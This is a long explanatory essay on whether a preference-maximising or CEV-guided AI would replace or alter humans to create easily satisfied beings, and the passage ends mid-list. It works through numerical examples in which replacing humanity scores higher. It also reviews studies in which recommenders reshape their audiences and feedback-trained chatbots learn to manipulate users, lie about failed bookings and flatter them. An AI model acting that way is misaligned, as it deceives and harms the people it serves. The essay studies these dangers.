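# Would an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes create people who are easier to satisfy?

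## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial intelligence (AI) whose task is to satisfy as many wants as possible can either change the world to give existing people what they want or create people who want what the world already has. If the AI's score depends only on how well wants match the world, the task gives it no reason to favour existing people, and creating new ones may well take fewer resources.

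Moral philosophers meet this problem when they ask what makes a life go well and whether creating more lives is good. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, meet it when they ask what goal to give a very capable machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the machine should act on what humanity would want if it were better informed and wiser. The question is whether an AI with that goal, usually called CEV, would still fill the world with easily satisfied people. These are people, biological or digital, whose wants are simple and take few resources to meet. An ambitious engineer who is skilled enough to get what she wants would not count.

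### Preferences and pleasure

Preference satisfaction is the degree to which the world is as a person wants it to be, whether or not that person feels pleased. It can range from 0, where none of the person's wants are met, to 1, where all of them are. A novelist's wish to be read after her death is satisfied if people read her then, although she will never know. A man who wants a faithful wife and wrongly believes he has one may be content, but his want is unsatisfied.

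For most people, what they want and what pleases them usually coincide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* estimates the overlap at about 90 percent for its writer's own selfish wants. It also gives cases where the two differ: people who would refuse to enter a machine that supplies blissful experiences, a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling.

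Two moral theories follow from the two ideas. Hedonistic utilitarians want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, defines preference utilitarianism as the theory that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. An AI that maximised pleasure could plug everyone into the bliss machine, but one that maximised preference satisfaction could not, at least while people want a real life. Deceiving them wouldn't help, because falsely believing that you have what you want doesn't satisfy the want. But the AI could still choose which wants there are to satisfy. For example, a being whose only wish is that a certain stone should stay where it is would score 1 for as long as the stone lay still, perhaps without feeling anything.

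### Utility-maximising AI

A utility-maximising AI picks whichever available outcome scores highest on a fixed numerical measure. "Utility" is the name of the score, which need not measure pleasure or usefulness. Suppose a hospital puts such an AI in charge of admissions and scores it on the share of patients who go home healthy. Better nursing would raise the share, but so would turning away the very sick and admitting people with sprained ankles. If that raises the share more than better nursing does, the AI turns the sick away. It would be applying the measure correctly, but the measure depends on which patients it admits.

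Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, in which researchers train an AI to make humans smile and it ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Those faces satisfy the AI's measure of success without involving any people. The hospital example is a closer parallel to an AI that creates people with few wants and then satisfies those wants, because the patients who go home are real people and really are healthy.

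### Comparing populations

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, starts with utilitarians' agreement that if the number of people who will ever exist is constant, we should promote the sum of their well-being. This principle does not settle whether a couple would make the world better by having a child who would live a good life, or what an AI should do if it can decide how many people there will be and what they will be like.

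On the total view, a population is better the larger the sum of its members' welfare, while on the average view it is better the higher their average welfare. Suppose welfare consists only of preference satisfaction, and ten people are each at 0.9, for a total of 9 and an average of 0.9. Adding ten people at 0.5 raises the total to 14 but lowers the average to 0.7, so the population is better on the total view and worse on the average view. Suppose instead that the ten new people have wants so modest that the world already meets them all, which puts each of them at 1. The total rises to 19 and the average to 0.95, so the population is better on both views. Because easily satisfied people score high on this measure by definition, switching from the total view to the average view does not by itself rule out creating them.

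### Adding, replacing and altering

Discussions of the problem often run together three acts that call for different objections.

An AI adds easily satisfied people when it creates newcomers with few wants, perhaps on empty land or inside a computer, and leaves everyone else as they are. Since this doesn't kill anyone or alter anyone's mind, a critic has to argue that such lives are not worth adding, or that they use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

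Replacement means ending or neglecting existing lives so that the resources can support new ones. The obvious objection is that the victims want to go on living. The LessWrong post *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* shows how much adding and replacing can differ. It compares a life containing 95 units of utility with one containing 100. It argues for creating the better life if given the choice, but against killing the person with 95 to make way for the person with 100 if the first already exists and has most of that life ahead. The post also discusses an apparently circular ranking of human and animal populations. Its author later traced the problem to a failure to distinguish a world in which nobody ever creates the humans from one in which someone creates them and then kills them to make more animals.

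Altering changes what people want without changing which people exist. Zinke describes it as one of two ways to satisfy a preference, the other being to change the facts, and argues that aiming at it seems morally right in some cases. A plausible example is a therapist who helps a patient lose a craving that the patient hates. But few would call it a favour to make someone dependent on heroin, even if that person then truly preferred heroin to everything else and a supplier kept satisfying the preference.

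The usual explanation is that people have wants about their wants. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that this fact, together with people's ability to change their minds about which preferences are good for them to have, undermines the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. Even someone who keeps that idea can say that a person's wish to stay as they are counts against altering them, much as a wish to live counts against replacing them. But a large enough gain in satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh either wish. It is harder to object to adding people on these grounds, because a person who does not yet exist has no earlier wishes for the AI to override. Any wish that stands in the way must belong to somebody else.

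### History of the worry

An earlier version of the question came up in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that AI systems should learn to value happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a drug would satisfy such a system, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", which it would replace us with as soon as it had the power. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, friends, freedom and health. He wrote that he listened for happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

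The two were arguing about outward signs of happiness. A mannequin has no welfare, so the failure Yudkowsky described is one of measurement, and a better model of what smiles stand for might in principle fix it. A better model would not solve the problem for preferences, because if the new people exist and their wants are satisfied, even an AI that understands them perfectly will count those wants in full.

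The preference version was in circulation by May 2007, when a user named DanielLC put a question to Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If the aim is to make preferences and the universe coincide, he asked, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?" That is a question about altering. Wei Dai (2010) quoted it on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, and widened it. He imagined a superintelligent AI with this utility function:

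U(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to the people who exist in w

Here w is a complete history of the world. He wrote that such an AI might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy, or might use its intelligence to persuade us to be happier with things as they are. Because w includes the people the AI kills, their thwarted preferences stay in the sum, but the new people's satisfaction only has to outweigh that loss.

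Wei Dai then tried counting only the people who exist when the AI decides. That removes the incentive to create people who are easy to please, but it makes the measure change with every birth and death. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would do best by its present measure if it froze the list of people at once. Mitchell Porter, a commenter, replied that only a badly programmed AI would confuse a measure that changes over time with one frozen at a single moment. Freezing the list also raises a moral difficulty. Wei Dai asked whether the preferences of whoever happens to be alive at some arbitrary moment should shape the whole future.

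Other replies were about altering existing people. Hal Finney thought persuasion would not be a disaster, because there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade human beings, and because people have long been advised to enjoy life as they find it. Wei Dai answered that if persuasion had such limits, the AI would modify us physically instead. A commenter called mattnewport found the prospect disturbing but was less worried about people changing their own wants, because he saw many more books on resisting short-term temptation than on learning to be satisfied with being fat or poor. The number of such books is weak evidence of what people would do with full control of their own minds, but it does suggest that many would not choose the wants that are easiest to satisfy.

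Later LessWrong posts made the claim more bluntly. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* says "we all know" that an AI programmed with conventional utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy or, in the hedonistic version, who are easier to make happy. The post includes no calculation, and at least one commenter doubted that a calculation would support the claim. It would do so only if a given stock of resources yields more satisfaction when the AI uses it for the new creatures than for us, after allowing for any losses from the changeover.

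A proposal for a safe AI ran into the same difficulty. In *Brief Question about FAI approaches* ("FAI" means friendly AI, or AI that is safe and beneficial), a writer who signs as Dolores proposed a machine that would model everyone affected by a choice, ask the models how satisfied they were on a bounded scale, and maximise the average. When commenters asked what would happen when the population changed, Dolores conceded that if the machine naively added in the utility of new people, its fastest route to a high score would be to kill the human race and build barely sapient "happy monsters" that take few resources to build and report maximum happiness all the time. The proposed fix was to also require every action to maximise both the utility of all foreseeable minds and the utility of all minds now alive. A single action generally can't maximise two different quantities, so the requirement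 still needs a rule for the cases that matter, where the two conflict.

### Why extrapolated wishes look like an answer

Yudkowsky introduces coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision without helping him. He would choose box B if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. CEV applies the idea to the whole species, and is what people would agree that they want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky intended it as a starting point, a way of finding out what people want a powerful AI to do, which might turn out to be something other than running CEV.

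CEV is attractive because it uses people's wishes to decide what the AI should do. The AI in Wei Dai's formula instead adds up satisfied wants, so it does best by favoring wants that take few resources to satisfy. Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 list in June 2004 that the collective volition makes the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. People also care about much more than their own comfort, including who comes after them and what those successors will be like. Presumably most of them would object to making way for creatures that want nothing but an undisturbed stone. In answer to Wei Dai's worry about the arbitrary moment, a commenter called wedrifid similarly argued that many people now alive have altruistic preferences, which can take future people into account.

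CEV also begins from the wishes of the "billions now in existence", so an AI could not initially gain an advantage by creating people who agree with it. But an AI that followed CEV would still have reason to create easily satisfied people if a better-informed humanity wanted them.

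## How adding up satisfied preferences favours people who are easy to please

An AI that follows Wei Dai's formula adds up satisfaction over everyone in the outcome, including anyone it has created. Suppose it has a limited stock of resources, R units in all, which might be energy, land or computer hardware. Suppose also that a person of a certain kind needs c units to reach a satisfaction of s. The AI can then support R ÷ c people of that kind, and its score is:

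total satisfaction = (R ÷ c) × s = R × (s ÷ c)

R is the same whichever people the AI supports, so the score is highest when all the resources go to the kind of person with the most satisfaction per unit of resource, s ÷ c. The AI can raise this ratio by making people more satisfied or by choosing people who need fewer resources. Satisfaction cannot exceed 1, so fully satisfying someone who is already at 0.9 raises the ratio by only about 11 percent. Resource needs can fall much further, and a person who reaches the same satisfaction with a hundredth of the resources has a ratio a hundred times higher.

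If the AI could not create people, it would give each unit of resources to whichever existing person gained most from it. The first units usually help a person more than later ones, as a first meal helps more than a fifth, so the AI would tend to share the resources out. An AI that can create people can instead keep making new ones and giving them their first units. It can also design them never to want more than a few units.

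### A worked example

Suppose the budget is 1,000,000 units and 1,000 people already exist. In option A the AI spends everything on them. In option B it creates 100,000 people who need very little and gives the existing people nothing.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 1,000, at 0.9 each | 1,000, at 0 each |
| New people | none | 100,000, at 1.0 each |
| Units per supported person | 1,000 | 10 |
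| Total satisfaction | 900 | 100,000 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.9 | about 0.99 |

Option B scores higher on both the total view and the average view. Each time the AI takes 1,000 units from an existing person, it loses 0.9 points and gains 100 new people at 1.0 each, a net gain of 99.1. Even if the AI could bring every existing person to 1.0 without using more units, option A would total only 1,000. Option B would still have the higher total if the AI used up 99 percent of the budget on the changeover. The remaining 10,000 units would support 1,000 new people, and their total of 1,000 is more than option A's 900.

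The two views differ in how strongly they favour abandoning the last few existing people. On the total view, abandoning the last person adds 99.1 points, the same as abandoning the first. On the average view, abandoning the first person raises the average by about 0.008, but abandoning the last raises it by less than a millionth, so even a slight additional reason to keep a few of the existing people would outweigh the gain.

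An AI that maximised average satisfaction would still not spend the budget on a larger number of half-satisfied ordinary people, because they would lower the average, whereas the new people in option B raise it.

### When killing adds to the score

Option B does not require the AI to kill anyone directly, although people who receive nothing will presumably die. On the total view, a person at 0 who uses no resources adds nothing to the score whether alive or dead, so killing that person would not raise the total.

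Killing does raise the total if living people hold on to resources that the AI cannot otherwise get. Each death then frees 1,000 units, and the total rises by the same 99.1 points as before. But killing lowers the total if the person uses 1,000 units and produces more than 991 for the AI to spend on others. That output adds over 99.1 points by supporting new people, and the person's own 0.9 brings the sum above the 100 points that the freed units would provide.

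On the average view, the result depends on whether the average includes people who have died. Wei Dai's formula covers a complete history of the world, and an average taken over the same people would stay at about 0.99 after the 1,000 had died. If the AI averaged only over people alive at the end, the 1,000 deaths would raise the average from 0.99 to 1.0. The total view would create a similar incentive if frustrated wants counted as negative. A neglected person might then score -0.5, and the AI could limit the loss by ending that person's life early, unless the thwarted wish to live counted for more.

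The AI might also alter the 1,000 existing people. If it could give them wants that take only 10 units per person to meet, it could support them with 10,000 units and use the other 990,000 to support 99,000 newcomers. There would then be 100,000 people at 1.0, which gives the same total as option B and a slightly higher average. Leaving aside what the alteration itself would take and the wishes people had beforehand, the AI therefore has no reason to prefer neglecting the existing people to altering them.

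One commenter on LessWrong suggested subtracting a penalty for every death the AI causes. In the worked example, the penalty would have to exceed 99.1 points per death, about 110 times the 0.9 points an existing person contributes. It would have to rise as the AI found ways to create people who needed fewer units, and would have to exceed 999.1 points if newcomers needed 1 unit each. The same commenter said the AI could avoid any such penalty by making humanity infertile and waiting a few generations.

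### The "Genocidal Conclusion" and its critics

A writer on LessWrong called this result the "Genocidal Conclusion" and argued step by step that total utilitarianism leads to it. The argument starts with a prosperous human population. Someone adds a large number of creatures whose lives are barely worth living, which makes the humans slightly better off, so nobody loses. Resources then move from the humans to the creatures, assuming the creatures gain at least as much as the humans lose. Repeating these steps many times leaves a huge population of creatures and a small one of humans, all with lives barely worth living. The creatures may be mice, people with no sympathy for others, or machines that each want to make one particular kind of paperclip. Then an asteroid approaches, and only one group can be saved. Since every individual is equally well off, a utilitarian saves the larger group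 and humanity dies out.

The writer concluded that maximising utility is the right aim only when nobody can create new people or creatures. When someone can, the writer thought we should also care about what kinds of creatures exist, and favour those that value things like friendship, knowledge and love.

A critic objected that the writer had assumed what needed proving. A utilitarian has to accept that some number of happy mice matters as much as one happy human, but replacing humans with mice is a good use of resources only if mice yield more welfare from the same resources. The critic guessed that one human is worth something like 100,000 mice, and doubted that mice would yield more.

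To include this objection in the worked example, let w be how much a new person's satisfaction counts compared with an existing person's. Option B then scores 100,000 × w, against 900 for option A, so option B scores higher whenever w is above 0.009. Option A scores higher only if an existing person's satisfaction counts more than about 111 times as much as a new person's.

At the critic's ratio, w is 0.00001 and option B scores 1, far less than the existing people score. Matching them would take 90 million such creatures, which at 10 units each would cost 900 times the budget. For mice to outscore the existing people within the budget, each mouse would have to cost less than a 90,000th of what a human costs. A mouse eats very roughly a two-hundredth as much as a person. People also use houses, hospitals and much else that mice do without, but including these is unlikely to bring a mouse's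 relative cost below a 90,000th.

The writer replied that mice need far fewer resources for their pleasures than humans need to satisfy complicated preferences. This is true, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to favour mice. The writer also replied that if human goods count for so much more than animal pleasure, we would be allowed to inflict large harms on animals for small human gains, which many utilitarians would find hard to accept. The writer preferred to consider existing humans and existing animals equally but to prioritise humans when deciding whom to create.

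If the ratio of 100,000 to 1 is roughly right, the critic has the stronger argument about mice. But neither the critic nor the writer gave evidence for or against the ratio, and an AI could search every kind of mind it was able to build, not just existing animals, for one that gave more weighted satisfaction per unit than the 0.0009 it gets from existing people. Such a mind could need far fewer resources than a human and still be complex enough to count for much more than a mouse. In a later exchange, the writer called it "almost certain" that a utilitarian AI would replace humanity with creatures whose wants are simpler. That confidence would be justified only if such a mind is possible and the AI's measure gives it enough weight.

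### Why the weight is hard to fix

Setting the weight requires comparing how satisfied two different people are, which economists and philosophers call interpersonal comparison. The LessWrong writer suggested starting from a life worth living. For a machine that wants paperclips, this would be a life that left the world with more paperclips than it would have had otherwise. A commenter pointed out that this fixes the zero point of the scale but not the size of its units. The AI needs both to calculate whether a newcomer adds to the total and by how much.

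If satisfaction is the share of wants met, as in the worked example, someone whose only want is met scores 1.0, while someone with fifty equally important wants, 45 of them met, scores 0.9. The measure itself favours simple wants. The LessWrong writer imagined a creature whose only desire is to live for one second and then die. If the AI counts satisfaction per life, this creature adds as much as a person who gets everything they want for 80 years. Counting satisfaction per year of life removes that advantage, because the person lives about 2.5 billion times as long. But a creature that lives for 80 years and wants only that a stone be left undisturbed would still add as much as that person, provided the stone is left undisturbed.

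In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that anyone who identifies welfare with preference satisfaction must use a measure of this kind. A bare ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are, so it can't show that one person is further up their ranking than another is up theirs, except at the very top and bottom. Comparisons in between are possible only if the gaps between options have definite sizes and the scale has limits. Hausman argues that the only correct method is then the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's best conceivable outcome at 1 and their worst at 0. His reason is that if two people are both at the bottom, the world satisfies neither person's preferences at all, so neither can be less satisfied than the other.

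Under the zero-one rule, the AI is right to put the newcomers at 1.0, and w is 1. Hausman concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off under this rule, because their lives fall further short of the best they can imagine. An AI could exploit this by creating people who cannot imagine anything better than what they have. A commenter on a summary of the paper objected that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replied that this holds only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. Bacteria without such preferences would be left out of the sum, but a simple being that clearly had them would still count as much as a human.

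Hausman thinks the rule conflicts with our judgments about who is better off, and treats this as a reason to stop identifying welfare with preference satisfaction. In a critical note, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only option. She adds that his requirement that a theory of welfare allow ethically acceptable comparisons also counts against other plausible theories. If Hausman is right about the rule, a preference utilitarian can't avoid option B by giving newcomers a low weight. Weintraub's objection, if correct, leaves a low weight possible, but it would need a justification that doesn't come from the newcomers' preferences alone.

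If we instead measured how strongly people want things, a faint wish about a stone would count for little beside a parent's wish for a child to recover, but strength is hard to infer from behaviour. Multiplying a person's utility function u by any positive number b and adding any constant a gives a new function, a + b × u, that predicts exactly the same choices, including choices between gambles. The weight w works like b, so a newcomer would behave the same way whether it counted for 0.008 of an existing person, in which case option A wins, or for 0.010, in which case option B wins.

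In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), the philosopher Christian List argues that the evidence fits many conflicting assignments of utility, understood as something a person experiences, but that we can still compare people's utility by adopting conventions. He compares this to translation, where rival ways of assigning meanings to a speaker's words may fit everything the speaker does, yet settled conventions let people translate. We could similarly give moral significance to certain states, for instance by deciding that relief from agony counts equally for everyone. Or we could assume a fixed link between utility and an observable sign, for instance by taking a certain kind of scream to indicate a certain amount of pain.

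Such conventions are fairly safe among humans, who have similar bodies and did not design themselves to score well, but much less safe when an AI designs the people, because it can choose both their minds and the signs they show. If screams of joy counted as a sign of intense satisfaction, the AI would have reason to create beings that scream with joy when they see a stone.

Even a perfect measure of intensity would not protect the existing people. Robert Nozick, a critic of utilitarianism, imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. In the worked example, a single being that used up the entire budget would beat option A if its satisfied wants were more than 900 times as intense as an existing person's. Capping each being's intensity at the human maximum would rule out the monster, but the AI could still create many beings that reach the cap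 and each use little of the budget. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss methods that give every agent's preferences an equal say, which would mostly prevent any being from gaining an advantage through intensity alone. They point out that a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

### Digital minds that need very little

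Shulman and Bostrom wanted to know what humans would owe to machine minds that could benefit from resources much more than humans can. They were not writing about an AI with a faulty goal. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and describe nine features that could help a digital mind become one.

One of these is needing few resources to live. A digital mind needs no food or housing, and it does not age or fall ill as a body does. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for the sake of argument, that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then sustain 120 times as much life, slightly more than the new people's 111-fold advantage in the worked example. If a month of digital life counts for as much as a month of human life, the example needs no larger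 advantage than this, even though its figures may look rigged.

A designer could also give a digital mind preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody presses a particular red button at least once. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to show that machines could have preferences than that they could feel pleasure. If a preference is just part of a good explanation of how a goal-directed system behaves, a machine can have one whether or not it is conscious.

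Some philosophers count only preferences that meet further conditions. They may exclude an obsessive wish to count blades of grass, or require that a person endorse the preference and feel something when it comes true. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a designer could probably meet such conditions. Virtual reality could give digital minds close equivalents of the love, knowledge, company and achievement that humans want, and those minds could endorse these wants and have the appropriate feelings. This makes it harder to exclude easily satisfied people on the grounds that their wants are trivial. Their wants could be much like ours and still take few resources to satisfy, because a virtual world would take few resources to run. These people would presumably need more resources than a mind that cares only about stars, so the conditions might reduce the AI's gain from creating easily satisfied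 people without removing it.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. A faster mind needs more hardware, so speed alone does not reduce the resources needed for each year of experience. But it lets one individual benefit from far more resources than a human could use in a lifetime.

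The best size for a mind is less certain, and it affects whether the AI would want easily satisfied people at all. If larger minds need more resources per unit of welfare, the greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds. If they need fewer, it comes from a few giant ones, whose wants might be neither simple nor easy to meet. Shulman and Bostrom consider it somewhat unlikely that human-sized minds would happen to be the best, although this is more plausible on theories that define well-being by reference to human experience. They add that large parts of the human brain, such as the tissue that processes fine visual detail, seem to contribute little to how aware we are or how much we matter. The case that a maximising AI would find something more efficient than humans is therefore stronger than the case that it would choose people with few wants. That choice follows more directly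 if the AI uses a measure, such as the share of wants met, that counts a simple mind as much as a complex one.

The lead objection in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways of outweighing humans. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals who are better than any human at turning resources into their own well-being, but list rapid reproduction among the ways of becoming one. The objection seems right about reproduction, because a being does not get more out of its resources by having many copies. But it does not apply to wants that take few resources to satisfy. Each newcomer in option B reaches 1.0 on 10 units, while an existing person needs 1,000 units to reach 0.9, so each newcomer is individually more efficient, even though it takes many of them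 to outweigh the humans.

Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would have us transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish, unless we were still useful. They do not recommend this. They compare giving everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A total utilitarian would consider the mixed policy about 99.99 percent as good as the best one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it may also be more than 90 percent as desirable as the best one from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

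The compromise depends on that growth in wealth. In the worked example, 0.01 percent of the budget is 100 units, a tenth of what one existing person uses. With a budget 10,000 times larger, 0.01 percent would be 1,000,000 units, enough to keep all 1,000 existing people at 0.9. To do so, the AI would give up 99,100 points out of a possible 1,000,000,000. People who were unsure which moral theory is correct might gladly accept that loss. But an AI that picks whichever outcome scores highest would not, unless the humans had something to bargain with or its measure gave existing people a claim of their own.

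## Evidence from AI systems that change the people they serve

No existing AI system creates people to raise its score. Researchers have instead studied the weaker claim that if a system's score depends on people's reactions, training may lead it to change those people, or to change which people it serves, whenever that raises the score more than better service would. Recommendation systems and chatbots are natural test cases because companies often score them on the clicks and ratings of whoever is using them.

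### A recommender that changes its audience

A news site might score its recommender on how accurately it predicts visitors' clicks. If half the visits come from people whose clicks it predicts 90 percent of the time, and half from people whose clicks it predicts 50 percent of the time, its accuracy is 70 percent. If the less predictable people then leave and the others visit twice as often, the number of visits stays the same but accuracy rises to 90 percent, even though the recommender is no better at predicting anyone's clicks.

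Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated such a site with ten types of visitor and ten types of article. At each step the program draws a visitor, favouring the types most loyal to the site. The recommender, a small neural network, puts one type of article at the top, and the visitor chooses what to click based on their interests. The loyalty of that visitor's type then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, so the site tends to lose the people it serves badly. The type's interest in the top article's topic also grows, which models the finding that people are more likely to believe a story they have seen before.

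Krueger and colleagues wrote both changes into the simulation, so their occurrence alone proves nothing. The experiment tested whether the training method could make them larger. Ordinary training adjusted the recommender to predict each click better and did not reward it for its effect on later visitors. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran 20 recommenders side by side and, after every ten steps, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This made a recommender more likely to be kept if its audience had become easier to predict, even if its skill at prediction had not improved.

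With the outer layer, accuracy rose faster over 20 trials. The mix of visitors and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of visitor. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, the outer layer produced more change when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was low. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

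The researchers found a similar effect in a much simpler game, in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the program's score in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. When they kept the same scoring rule but added the outer layer and a large population of programs, it often cooperated, which lowered its score in the current round but raised it in the next.

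One possible remedy is to rotate the programs through different copies of the environment, so that anything a program does to improve later results benefits a competitor instead. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation, where the audiences grew different from one another and a recommender suited to one was not necessarily suited to another.

The news simulation is the closest experimental parallel to an AI that selects a population. It draws one visitor at every step, so when one type of visitor leaves, other types fill those visits. A recommender scored on its total correct predictions would therefore gain from the same drift as one scored on its average. If a real site could not replace the people it lost, the total in the earlier example would fall from 70 correct predictions to 45. Krueger and colleagues call their model "an extremely crude representation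 of reality", and it does not show how far real recommenders have changed their audiences.

### Which of a person's ratings should count

Changing what people want raises the further problem of deciding which of their wants the AI should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. In their model the AI takes an action a in a situation s, while the person is in a cognitive state θ. That state covers everything that affects how the person rates what happens, including wants, beliefs and moods. Two rules describe each step:

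rating of the action = R_θ(s, a, s′)

probability of the next situation s′ and next cognitive state θ′ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The subscript θ on R means that the same person may rate the same action differently in a different state of mind. The a in the second rule means that the AI's actions help determine what that state of mind will be.

In one of their examples, an AI can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob starts out sceptical and rates being left alone at 10 and exposure at -100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 and being left alone at -100. If the AI stops, he becomes sceptical again.

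Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, over H steps:

always expose Bob: -100 + 100 × (H - 1)

always leave him alone: 10 × H

Over two steps, exposure totals 0 and leaving Bob alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the first step were more unpleasant, the AI would still do this, but only when planning further ahead. Carroll and colleagues study a class of simple cases where the AI can make one irreversible change to a person's ratings. They prove that, over a long enough period, the AI will make the change if the average rating afterwards is higher than any it could achieve otherwise.

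This objective is a one-person version of Wei Dai's formula, because the AI adds up ratings from whichever versions of Bob its actions produce. The obvious fix is to use only the ratings Bob gives at the start, which resembles Wei Dai's frozen list of people and has a similar weakness. It protects a sceptical Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI will keep him one, and will change him back if he somehow becomes sceptical.

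Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person gives at each step | Favours making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those the person gives at the end | Favours manipulation even over a single step |
| Initial | Those the person gives at the start | Can hold the person to wants they would have outgrown |
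| Natural shifts | Those the person would have given without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on that course, and can still permit harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, provided the person's ratings develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI little it can do |
| Myopic | Those for the next step only | Permits quick manipulation and makes the AI less capable |
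| Privileged | One set that the designers treat as correct | Requires a moral choice, and can still lead the AI to change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | May leave the AI nothing it can do |

Several of these objectives treat a sceptical Bob well but fail in other examples. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that maximises his initial ratings encourages him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, although he then dislikes it. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because without the AI, Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet. The myopic objective fails with clickbait, which raises a reader's immediate rating but lowers their trust in later recommendations.

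The cautious objectives do badly when influence would be welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at -100 while she is tired and at 100 once she is energised. Her ratings and the effects of the AI's actions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the ratings and effects can do both.

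One could reply that the model omits the relevant fact, which is that Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about which preferences to have, and say that adding them might help to show which influence is legitimate. But they doubt that designers could collect every such fact in practice. The reply seems to explain why the two cases differ, and it fits the earlier point that people's wants about their own wants count against altering them.

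Another objection is that the sum treats 100 points from one version of Bob as equal to 100 from another, which is as questionable as comparing satisfaction between people. Over ten steps, a sceptical Bob could prevent the change only by rating his first exposure below -800. If he were allowed to give such extreme ratings, the conspiracy-theorist Bob could respond with more extreme ratings of his own, and Carroll and colleagues see no natural point at which this would stop.

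The paper lists CEV under the privileged objective because CEV treats one idealised set of wishes as the standard. That removes the direct incentive to make people easier to please, since new or altered ratings don't change the standard. But Derek's case also applies to CEV. If the privileged wishes favour a world in which people come to want something else, an AI that maximises those wishes will change them.

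### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated. The conversations drew on about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

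- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage it, because these users approved of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
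- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

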